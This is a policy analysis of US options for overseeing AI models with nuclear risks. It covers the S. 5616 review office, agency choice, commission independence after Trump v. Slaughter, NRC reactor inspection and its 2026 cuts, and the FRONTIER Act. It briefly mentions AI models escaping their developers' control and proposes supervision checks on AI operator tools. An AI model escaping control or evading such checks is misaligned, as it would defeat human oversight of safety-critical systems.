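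An existing department already has lawyers, offices and a budget. It also has other goals, and AI safety may lose out when it conflicts with them, as reactor safety sometimes did at the Atomic Energy Commission.

A new agency's leaders would have one main job, and Congress could write hiring rules and legal powers to suit it. But the agency would have to recruit most of its experts, because the government has no large AI regulator whose staff it could take over, as the NRC took over the regulatory staff that the AEC had built up since the 1950s.

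### The AI Safety Review Office

The senators chose a new office in an existing department. On December 19, 2024, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary.

The office would have covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to US users. It would also have covered models of that size designed for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear subjects. A developer would have followed these steps:

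1. Test the model with an evaluation designed by the office, then submit the results and give notice that it wanted to release the model.
2. Supply any further material the under secretary requested. The under secretary could open a review, which had to finish within 90 days.
3. If the under secretary found "insufficiently mitigated" nuclear or other covered risks and banned the release, receive an explanation.
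4. Ask for another review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each would take up to 90 days.

A developer that lost two reviews and an appeal could have waited about nine months for a final decision. Knowingly releasing a banned model could have led to ten years in prison, and other violations could have led to fines of up to $1 million a day. These rules are much closer to a licensing system than the Energy Department programme in S. 2938, which could not block a model for failing its tests.

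The standard was also sensible. Testers would have measured uplift by comparing the model with a "baseline", meaning what a person could do without access to any covered model, though this baseline would have become less clear as models below the threshold improved.

One of the bill's two important weaknesses was its evaluation, which the sponsors described as a "take-home test", according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. A take-home test would work badly for nuclear weapon design, which needs testers with security clearances. NNSA would have had to do that part itself or write an unclassified substitute.

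The bill's other weakness was that it did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to end before releasing a model. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" and a 90-day review window, but the bill banned a release only after the under secretary had prohibited it. Unless later regulations closed this gap, a developer could have given notice and published a model's weights during the review.

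### Staff, money and time

S. 5616 dealt with recruitment better than most proposals for new agencies. NNSA, the Energy Department and six other bodies would each have had to lend the proposed office at least one employee for at least a year. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment, pay and dismissal. It would have needed experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. But it might still have lacked expertise in nuclear weapons, because NNSA could have sent just one person and a physicist doesn't necessarily know about weapons.

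The bill authorised $50 million, without saying how many years the money was supposed to last. If each of the 50 specialists cost $400,000 a year, including benefits and office space, their annual cost would be:

50 × $400,000 = $20 million

The whole sum would fund them for two and a half years, leaving nothing for computers or other staff. Congress would also have had to appropriate the money separately.

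The Commerce Secretary would have had 180 days to set up the office, which would have had a year from the bill's passage to produce its evaluation and regulations. If Congress had passed the bill the day the senators introduced it, the first review could have ended around March 2026, about a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. A new AI office therefore doesn't have to take many years to start work, but even on an ambitious timetable, it would make no decisions for more than a year.

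The bill had almost no chance of passing because the senators introduced it 15 days before the Congress ended. It lapsed on January 3, 2025, the same day Romney retired from the Senate.

Lawmakers have revived parts of the idea. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring back the post of under secretary for AI. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would write CAISI into law, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim support a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

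### Which agency should judge AI models?

A new agency would add little for two of the three AI-linked dangers. The NRC already regulates AI in civil plants, and an outside agency would struggle to supervise software in the military's warning systems, most of which is secret. The choice between a new agency and an existing one matters mainly for AI models that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The start-up times below are rough estimates.

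| | Commerce Department | Energy Department (NNSA) | NRC | New commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear expertise | Little; relies on NNSA | The most, including weapon design | Reactors and nuclear materials, not weapon design | None at first |
| Access to weapons secrets | Would need more cleared staff and secure computers | Already has both | Limited to what it needs for its own work | Would have to build it |
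| Conflicts of interest | Promotes US companies and exports | Uses AI in its own weapons work | Under pressure to approve reactors, but few ties to AI companies | Fewest at first |
| Start-up time | Months, because CAISI exists | Months, because NNSA already tests models | A year or more, with new powers and AI staff | Probably two years or more |
| Hiring | Competes with AI companies for AI experts | Has nuclear experts but needs more AI experts | Has been losing senior staff | Has to recruit almost everyone |

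The NRC is the weakest candidate. Its engineers know how to keep a reactor cool and account for nuclear material, but they don't design warheads. The agency is already short of experienced people for its own work.

NNSA is the best place for the tests. It has a conflict of interest because it wants to use AI models itself, but the conflict is milder than the AEC's, because Congress had told the AEC to help a nuclear industry grow. NNSA gains little when a company releases a model to the public, and much of its mission is to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, so it has less reason to hide a dangerous result.

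Commerce is more like the old AEC, because it helps American companies sell their products while also controlling exports for security reasons. Lau and colleagues, citing licensing records, report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Some of those buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though none of the approved chips had shipped by then. Commerce may have had good reasons for these approvals, but a department that must weigh sales against security in the same decision will find it hard to convince outsiders that it put security first.

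If Congress wanted to license AI models only for nuclear risk, it could have NNSA test each model and Commerce decide whether to block its release. Commerce would have to send NNSA's finding to Congress unedited, and explain in writing if it allowed a release that NNSA opposed. This would avoid building a second team of weapons experts, and responsibility for each decision would be clearer than it was at NNSA in 2012.

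A new commission makes more sense if Congress decides to license AI models for many risks at once, such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. No existing agency has expertise in all of these. Even then, the commission should probably borrow NNSA's nuclear testers rather than hire its own.

### Can a commission be independent?

The traditional reason to create a commission is to protect its decisions from the president. The NRC has five seats with fixed five-year terms, and no more than three members can belong to the same party. By law, the president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but this protection has largely disappeared since 2025.

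In June 2025 President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former NRC chairman, from the commission. Hanson said the president had acted without cause. Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned soon afterwards, and by August the NRC had only three members, the minimum it needs to make decisions.

An executive order of February 2025 also gave the White House more control over the NRC's rules by requiring the NRC and other independent agencies to submit important regulations for its review before publishing them. These reviews can catch a rule that conflicts with another agency's or costs more than it is worth, but they also let a president stop or weaken a safety rule before the public sees it. A future NRC regulation on AI in reactors would probably go through this review.

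The Supreme Court then decided the wider question in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He cited none of the reasons the law allows. The Court held, six to three, that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected such commissions.

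The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes writing binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and bringing lawsuits for the government. The three dissenting justices argued that the history was much less clear and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

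The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the president can almost certainly fire NRC commissioners at will too, because the NRC writes binding rules, grants licences and fines companies. The same would be true of a new AI licensing commission. On the same day, the Court upheld protections against removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which an AI commission would lack.

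The ruling also left open whether presidents can directly remove lower officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. This could matter for judges who hear objections to reactor licences and scientists who test AI models. If a president could dismiss them for an unwelcome result, separating the testers from the decision-makers would offer less protection.

### What Congress can still protect

A commission still has an advantage over an office with one leader, because its members can disagree in public. In 1956 Commissioner Thomas Murray told the Joint Committee about the experts' doubts over the Lake Erie reactor, and he later cast the only vote against the permit. An office led by one under secretary would have had no second leader to do either. A president can now remove a dissenting commissioner at once, but only after the dissent is public, and the removal would draw more attention to it.

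Congress can also set voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission can act. Suppose a five-member AI commission had the same party limit as the NRC and needed four votes to let a company release a model that had failed its nuclear tests. The president's party could hold only three seats, so at least one other member would have to agree. If the president removed the other two members, the commission would have only three votes and could not approve the release.

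If the commission instead needed four votes to block a release, a president could disable it by leaving seats empty. Congress should therefore require the extra votes to remove a protection and make it easy to keep one in place. But a commission with too few members might hold back a model that had become safe, so developers would need a way to appeal to a court.

Congress could also put some of the checking outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and the president can't fire its head. GAO could audit NNSA's tests and report whether Commerce followed the results. It could not license or ban anything, since the Constitution reserves that kind of power for the executive branch.

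As a result, S. 5616's simpler structure looks better now than it did in 2024. A commission would cost more and take longer to set up, and Congress can no longer promise that commissioners will be independent. The remaining safeguards depend heavily on Congress, which has to confirm appointees, read the reports and notice when something has gone wrong.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a single committee for nuclear affairs, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. It could send bills to both the House and the Senate, a power that joint committees normally lack. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

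The committee's members served long enough to learn a difficult subject, and they had access to secrets. After the Lake Erie dispute, they produced reforms within about a year. But the AEC's duty to inform them was not enough to make it do so promptly. It withheld the experts' warning in 1956 and the cooling test results in 1971 until it had little choice.

The committee also had the same conflict of interest as the agency it supervised. Its leaders wanted nuclear power to grow, and they often criticised the AEC for moving too slowly. In 1956 two of its members proposed that the government build six reactors of different designs, and Congress narrowly rejected the bill. In 1971 the committee was pressing for faster licensing as doubts about emergency cooling were emerging. With no rival committee responsible for safety, members of Congress with doubts had less influence.

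Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. The Armed Services committees now oversee NNSA and the military's warning systems. In the Senate, the Environment and Public Works Committee oversees the NRC, and the Commerce Committee oversees CAISI. A senator on one committee may never see evidence about AI failures that another committee has collected. Mies was partly complaining about this loss of attention when he said nuclear weapons had become "orphans" in Congress.

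### A joint or select committee on AI?

In late 2026 several Democrats proposed a new committee on AI. A select committee usually belongs to one chamber and has a particular task, often for a limited time, while a joint committee has members from both chambers.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a Senate select committee on September 9, and Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar request two weeks later. Luján said that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His proposed committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them.

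After Democrats won both chambers in November, the proposal became part of their Senate leadership contest. Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for their plans on AI and suggested a select committee. Van Hollen backed a bipartisan joint committee and compulsory independent evaluations of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Like Luján, he wanted the committee to complement the existing ones.

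The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) supports a joint select committee, mainly because of the risks of AI that automates AI research. A committee with that focus might pay little attention to nuclear warning systems unless Congress included them in its mandate.

The main opposition comes from people who would lose influence. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. In the House, some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. The opponents' motive is partly self-interest, but existing committees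 can start work in January, while a new one would first have to hire staff and agree on what it covers.

Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1 and had not taken a position on the committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled one out. House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus is an informal group, so it can't force a company or an agency to hand over evidence.

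For nuclear risk, the most useful version would be a small joint committee whose staff are cleared to see weapons information. It would have a legal right to reports on AI failures from the Defense Department, NNSA and the NRC, which would bring the evidence together as the old Joint Committee did. Existing committees should keep the power to write bills, so that other members can challenge the new committee if it becomes too close to the AI industry. Congress should also penalize withholding information, for example by limiting the travel funds of the official responsible, because the AEC twice ignored a disclosure duty that carried no penalty.

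## What does inspection add once a nuclear plant is running?

Inspection can catch problems that develop after the NRC grants a licence, such as worn parts, skipped maintenance and warnings that managers ignore. The NRC can respond with anything from an extra visit to an order to shut the plant down. Its inspectors are much less likely to find a hidden fault that has not yet caused trouble. In 2026, the agency also cut the time they spend inspecting.

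### How the NRC rates a running plant

Since April 2000 the NRC has supervised power reactors through its Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a grading system that many people considered subjective and inconsistent. At least two resident inspectors work at each plant, and specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and security. Owners also submit nearly two dozen performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC rates every reactor each quarter, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024) by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear.

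The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer* inspection report of December 2025 shows what inspectors do. Over three months at this South Carolina plant, they watched operators raise the reactor's power and respond to a fire in a pump motor. They also checked five decisions about whether faulty equipment was still fit for use, observed two emergency drills, and compared some of the owner's performance indicators with plant records.

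When inspectors find that an owner has done something wrong, the NRC gives the finding a colour. For most equipment faults, the colour depends on how much the fault added to the chance of damage to the reactor core:

- Green: less than 1 in a million
- White: 1 to 10 in a million
- Yellow: 10 to 100 in a million
- Red: more than 100 in a million

Take the imaginary plant that relies on two diesel generators and a steam-driven pump when it loses grid power. Its normal rate of core damage is one in a million per year. If the steam-driven pump is broken and nobody knows, only the generators are left:

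0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 per year

That is an increase of 19 in a million per year. If the pump is broken for three months, the fault adds about 5 in a million and the finding is White, but if it is broken for a whole year, the finding is Yellow. So an owner has a reason to find faults early.

The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how to respond. The current version is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

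| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the owner identified itself | Normal ("baseline") inspection |
| 2 | One or more other White results | Checks the owner's explanation and repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Also investigates how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Examines the whole organisation, and may order a shutdown |
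| 5 | The NRC is no longer reasonably sure that the owner will protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

The table makes the NRC's response more predictable, but the agency can still act outside it in an emergency. Escalation can also change an owner's behaviour. When performance declined at an Arizona plant in the 2000s, its owner at first blamed isolated events and statistical flukes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). Extra inspections found more problems, the plant moved further along the table, and the owner eventually replaced its senior managers.

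For 2025, the NRC (2026) put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in Column 1, its best performance category, and the other five in Column 2. The industry may well be that good, but a rating that almost every reactor shares does little to help predict which plant will have the next serious problem.

### One finding from start to finish

V.C. Summer was one of the five reactors in Column 2 because of a steam-driven pump like the one in the example. The pump sends water to the steam generators in an emergency and can work without electricity. A safety device shuts the pump down if it spins too fast, but worn parts can trigger the device at normal speed.

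The owner, Dominion Energy, had not refurbished the device since 2006. The company missed the problem during an overhaul in 2011 and again in 2014, when it reviewed an NRC notice about similar equipment. In March 2025 the pump shut itself down during a test after maintenance. Staff recorded the event but ranked it too low to trigger a proper investigation. The pump then failed a routine quarterly test.

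The NRC reported an apparent violation in December 2025, after a government shutdown delayed its paperwork, and rated the finding White in March 2026. Dominion replaced the worn parts that month. It also planned to replace the parts every ten and a half years and to look for similar gaps in the maintenance of other safety equipment.

In late May an NRC inspector spent about a week checking this work. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026) records that he accepted the explanation and most of the plan, but noticed that the new instructions had no consistent way to measure the fit between two of the parts. A poor fit could make the pump shut down again. The NRC closed the finding in July, but the plant stayed in Column 2 because of a second White finding, also about this pump's maintenance.

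The fault became obvious when the pump failed, and inspectors had not found the worn part before then. Their main contribution was valuable but came afterwards, when they made the owner explain why it had missed the problem for 19 years and checked that it was fixing the cause.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident shows why a licence is not enough. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A valve opened to relieve pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean it had closed.

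Emergency pumps started automatically and could have replaced the lost water. But the operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system. They misread their instruments, thought it had too much water, and cut the flow. About half of the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if plant staff had left the emergency pumps running. It put only part of the blame on the operators, who had poor training and confusing procedures and faced more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes. Licensing reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks and given much less attention to small leaks that operators had to diagnose for themselves.

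In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency flow too early. The reactor was running at only 9% power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The NRC also knew about the 1977 event but had not alerted other plants to the operators' mistake.

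The Kemeny Commission also criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and giving too little attention to those already running. The agency then made sure every plant had resident inspectors and improved operator training and control rooms. An inspector on site might not have stopped the accident once it began at 4 a.m., but a good system for sharing warnings from 18 months earlier could have prevented it.

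### The industry's own inspectors

Kemeny's commission wanted the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. Electricity companies had already begun planning a body to do this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and founded it in December 1979. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to watch how a plant works and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

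INPO can't revoke a licence, but a bad grade costs the company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of others. Its inspectors can also ask for more than the legal minimum. The main drawback is that its plant reports are confidential. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak openly, but the public can't tell whether INPO missed a problem or a company ignored its advice.

NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, says INPO's work complements the NRC's inspections and should not replace them. That seems right, because INPO depends on the companies it grades. Those companies share a strong interest in avoiding another accident, but that interest is weaker when one of them wants to postpone an expensive repair.

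### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the reactor water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and depended on its emergency systems.

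The corrosion had taken years and left signs outside the lid. Rust and boric acid clogged air filters in the reactor building so quickly that workers had to change them every few days. During a shutdown in 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured deposits flowing from openings above the lid. They did not clean off all the deposits, so nobody could see the metal underneath. The owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings that would have made inspection easier.

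The NRC had inspectors on site throughout. They knew about the filters, and at least one had received a report with the photograph, but nobody connected the clues. The agency considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it had less reason to look closely. Its normal inspections did not require checking the lid for this kind of damage.

The NRC still had a chance to act. In 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but the company argued that the risk was low and offered to stop on February 16, which the NRC accepted.

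The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced this decision, though the agency's chairman at the time disputed that. In 2004 GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant in such a case. FirstEnergy had also given the agency inaccurate information about its earlier inspections. So the NRC had the legal power it needed, but it relied on poor evidence, and the owner benefited from the delay.

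The NRC eventually rated the finding Red, kept the reactor closed until March 2004 and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000, 60 times the Red threshold. The plant went from apparently good performance to nearly the worst rating without the gradual decline that the Action Matrix is supposed to detect.

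### A board that can only advise

The NRC does not regulate the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review safety at sites such as the plutonium facility at Los Alamos and the Hanford site in Washington state. The board's experts inspect the sites, and the board can send formal recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must reply publicly. The department does not have to follow them, according to the Exchange Monitor. The board also can't fine a contractor or close a building.

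Advice can still improve safety. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the Los Alamos plutonium facility could expose people outside the site to far more radiation than the department's guideline allowed. The department accepted the recommendation, removed flammable material and strengthened parts of the building. But the board was still raising safety questions about the facility in October 2025. An NRC order could have set a deadline and made it illegal to keep operating after that.

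Because the board relies on persuasion, it also needs good information. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access to some sites, staff and documents. Congress responded by strengthening the board's right of access in the fiscal 2020 defence law. The same law stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, which made it harder to keep enough members for the board to function.

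GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that earlier reviews attributed the board's declining effectiveness largely to bad relationships among its members. By 2025 the board had fixed most of the problems, but it had too few members to use its formal powers.

The board needs three members for a quorum and lost it in early 2025. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left when his term ended that October, making Patricia Lee the only member. Her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, still described her as the only member in December 2025. Summers had delegated a few powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department. But GAO expected the board to lose its ability to issue formal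 recommendations after a year without a quorum, which The Spokesman-Review said would be in January 2026.

The board's engineers can still inspect sites and write letters, but the Energy Secretary will find those easier to ignore than a formal recommendation. If Congress creates an oversight body for military AI, it should let members serve until their successors take office, so that a president can't weaken the body by not nominating anyone.

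### The 2026 cuts to reactor inspection

On March 25, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved the largest changes to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. The staff's plan, set out in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), would cut baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%. The figures are hours per year:

| Subject | Before | Staff plan | Hours cut |
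|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Indicators, fault correction and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

The commissioners changed the plan in two ways. Staff wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners voted to hold it every three years. They also kept a team inspection of how owners find and fix faults, which staff had wanted to drop as a routine inspection. The team will have two members instead of four and visit every three years instead of every two. NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, calculate that the first change saves about 117 hours a year and the second adds back 35. That would leave:

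1,245 − 117 + 35 = 1,163 hours

This is a 42% cut, although the NRC still describes it as 38%. Some of the saved time may go to other inspections, since Obadina and Siwy say it is available for "higher-priority oversight".

The NRC's main reason is that plants have become safer. Between 2000 and 2024, the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60%. Emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved. Plants have had about 70% fewer findings worse than Green per year since 2015 than in the previous 15 years. Staff also found that some inspections rarely uncovered anything, and they used AI tools to look for overlaps between procedures. Congress had asked for a more efficient programme in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and the president told the agency in Executive Order 14300 to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

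Better equipment explains some of these improvements. But plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 or more hours a year, so the figures can't show that they would do as well with 1,200. An inspection that finds nothing may also be useful, because plant workers who expect one are more likely to keep their work in order. Crowell adds that baseline hours peaked near 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012, so the long-term cut is larger than the staff's comparison suggests.

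### Fewer published findings

The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a finding. In most cases, an issue must now have had an actual effect, such as disabling a pump. If a fault has only reduced a safety margin, the owner still has to fix it, but it will usually appear only in the owner's internal records. The worn device at V.C. Summer might have been in this category until it shut the pump down.

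Earlier in 2026 the NRC changed its table so that a plant can no longer reach Column 3 through White findings alone, however many it has. White findings that the owner identifies also no longer count towards the plant's column, which gives owners a reason to look for their own mistakes. But several modest failures can have a single cause, such as poor management, and the NRC is less likely to detect that cause under the new table.

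Critics inside the NRC worried about the combination of changes. Crowell supported most of them, but he cited a dissenting staff view that the NRC might miss small problems before they grew. He also called it "essential" to keep a yearly engineering inspection, but did not prevail. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Douglas Weaver thought the cuts would not reduce safety, though he agreed that engineering inspections find hidden weaknesses before they become serious. The staff's own list of drawbacks includes missing some of these weaknesses.

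The staff plan also reduced the hours for checking boric acid corrosion, the cause of the damage at Davis-Besse. Owners know far more about this danger than they did in 2002, and many have replaced their reactor lids, so a smaller check may be enough. But the good record that justifies the cut is partly a result of the extra checks that followed Davis-Besse.

Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane compared the changes to Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where regulators let the plant's owner largely police itself. An unnamed NRC employee told Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". The employee did not expect another major accident but thought the NRC would miss more problems. Stephen Burns, another former chair, said the reduction was not "evil" in itself but needed careful evaluation.

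Security inspection is changing too. Congress requires mock attacks on each plant at least every three years. The NRC has organised these exercises and supplied the attackers, but after the current cycle plant owners will run them while the NRC observes, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The law firm also reports that cybersecurity inspections now happen every three years instead of every two. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects to ending the NRC-led exercises in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). An owner that designs its own test may avoid the plant's weakest points, although NRC inspectors will still be present.

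The NRC plans to review the new engineering inspection after 24 months. Because the inspection follows a three-year cycle, about a third of plants may not have had one by then. A broader assessment is due in December 2028. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC's commissioners said staff could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly. They also told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's resources move "from oversight to licensing". This is close to the imbalance that Kemeny criticised in 1979.

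Congress may find future cuts to inspection harder to follow. NRC staff can now change the process without a vote by the commissioners, and Morgan Lewis says they may announce changes in internal notes that are not always public. Congress could require the NRC to publish any large reduction in inspection before it takes effect.

### What inspectors can and cannot detect

Inspectors are good at finding problems that leave evidence. They can notice that a pump takes longer to start each quarter, that workers have skipped a step, or that a repair keeps being postponed to the next shutdown. They can also find suppressed warnings, because they read the plant's fault records and workers can speak to them without telling a manager. But they may still fail to understand what they see, as happened at Davis-Besse.

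They are less likely to find a flaw that appears only in a rare emergency, or to notice false information in a convincing report. They also check only a sample. Under the new rules, inspectors will study at least seven selected problems in depth at each site every year, while a plant may record thousands. If a plant has 5,000 records and inspectors pick seven at random, the chance that they choose a particular one is:

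7 ÷ 5,000 = 0.14%

Inspectors choose the records that look most important, which greatly improves their chances of finding a serious problem. But this depends on the plant ranking its problems properly, and V.C. Summer ranked the first pump shutdown too low.

AI could make this weakness worse. Some owners already use software to sort fault records, and a flawed program could rank the same kind of warning too low at every plant that used it. Inspectors can test for this without understanding the program. If they check 60 low-ranked records at random and find none ranked wrongly, the 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than about 5% of such records are misranked. The check would take a few days and would need repeating after each major software update.

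An AI program that advises operators during emergencies would be harder to judge, because there might be no real emergencies to learn from. Inspectors could watch operators use the program in a simulator and secretly feed it a false sensor reading to see whether anyone noticed. They could also check whether operators ever reject its advice. These checks would show whether people were still supervising the program, but they wouldn't prove that it was safe.

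Timing is the most immediate problem, because an owner may not report a change such as a new AI tool for two years. The NRC's commissioners have cut engineering inspections, in which specialists would examine such a change, to one every three years. Resident inspectors may notice the tool sooner, but few are likely to be AI experts. The NRC could require owners to tell it before they first use AI in work that affects safety, and send a specialist within a year. These visits would take only a small part of the time the NRC has saved by cutting inspections.

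## Could AI developers be kept under continuing oversight?

Congress could put AI developers under continuing oversight, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the bill that comes closest to doing so. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require outside checks on the largest developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. But it gives NNSA no role, and its definition of risk may leave out much of the help a model could give someone building a radiological device.

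### Three tiers of developer

Like S. 2938, the U.S. House bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts their developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a risk report no later than each model's release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
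| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; report every three months on risks from models used internally |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Keep a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

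The tiers spare small companies heavy costs, but they are based on company size, and a small company can have a dangerous model. At the prices used earlier for S. 2938, the computing needed to reach the threshold costs about $140 million, far less than the $1 billion that triggers an audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models came to need less computing.

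### What counts as catastrophic

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
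- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A radiological device might not seriously injure 50 people. When scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned caesium source in 1987, four people died. But contamination in the middle of a large city could easily do more than $1 billion in damage, so the property test would probably matter more.

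The words "not publicly available" are a bigger problem. The bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Much of what has been written about radioactive sources is public, and a model may help mainly by finding the right facts, putting them in order and correcting a user's mistakes. In Amazon's trial, novices with a model wrote materially better radiological plans than novices with only the internet. A developer could argue that every fact in those plans was public, so its model posed no catastrophic risk under the bill. Congress could avoid this argument by basing the definition on how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm, rather than on whether the information is public.

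The bill does little about the other two nuclear dangers. It excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so it would not restrain the military's use of a model in a warning system. It also would not cover an AI tool that gave bad advice to operators at a civil nuclear plant, because the tool would not be helping with a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control.

### Auditors and verifiers

The annual audit checks whether a large developer follows its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could pass, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans.

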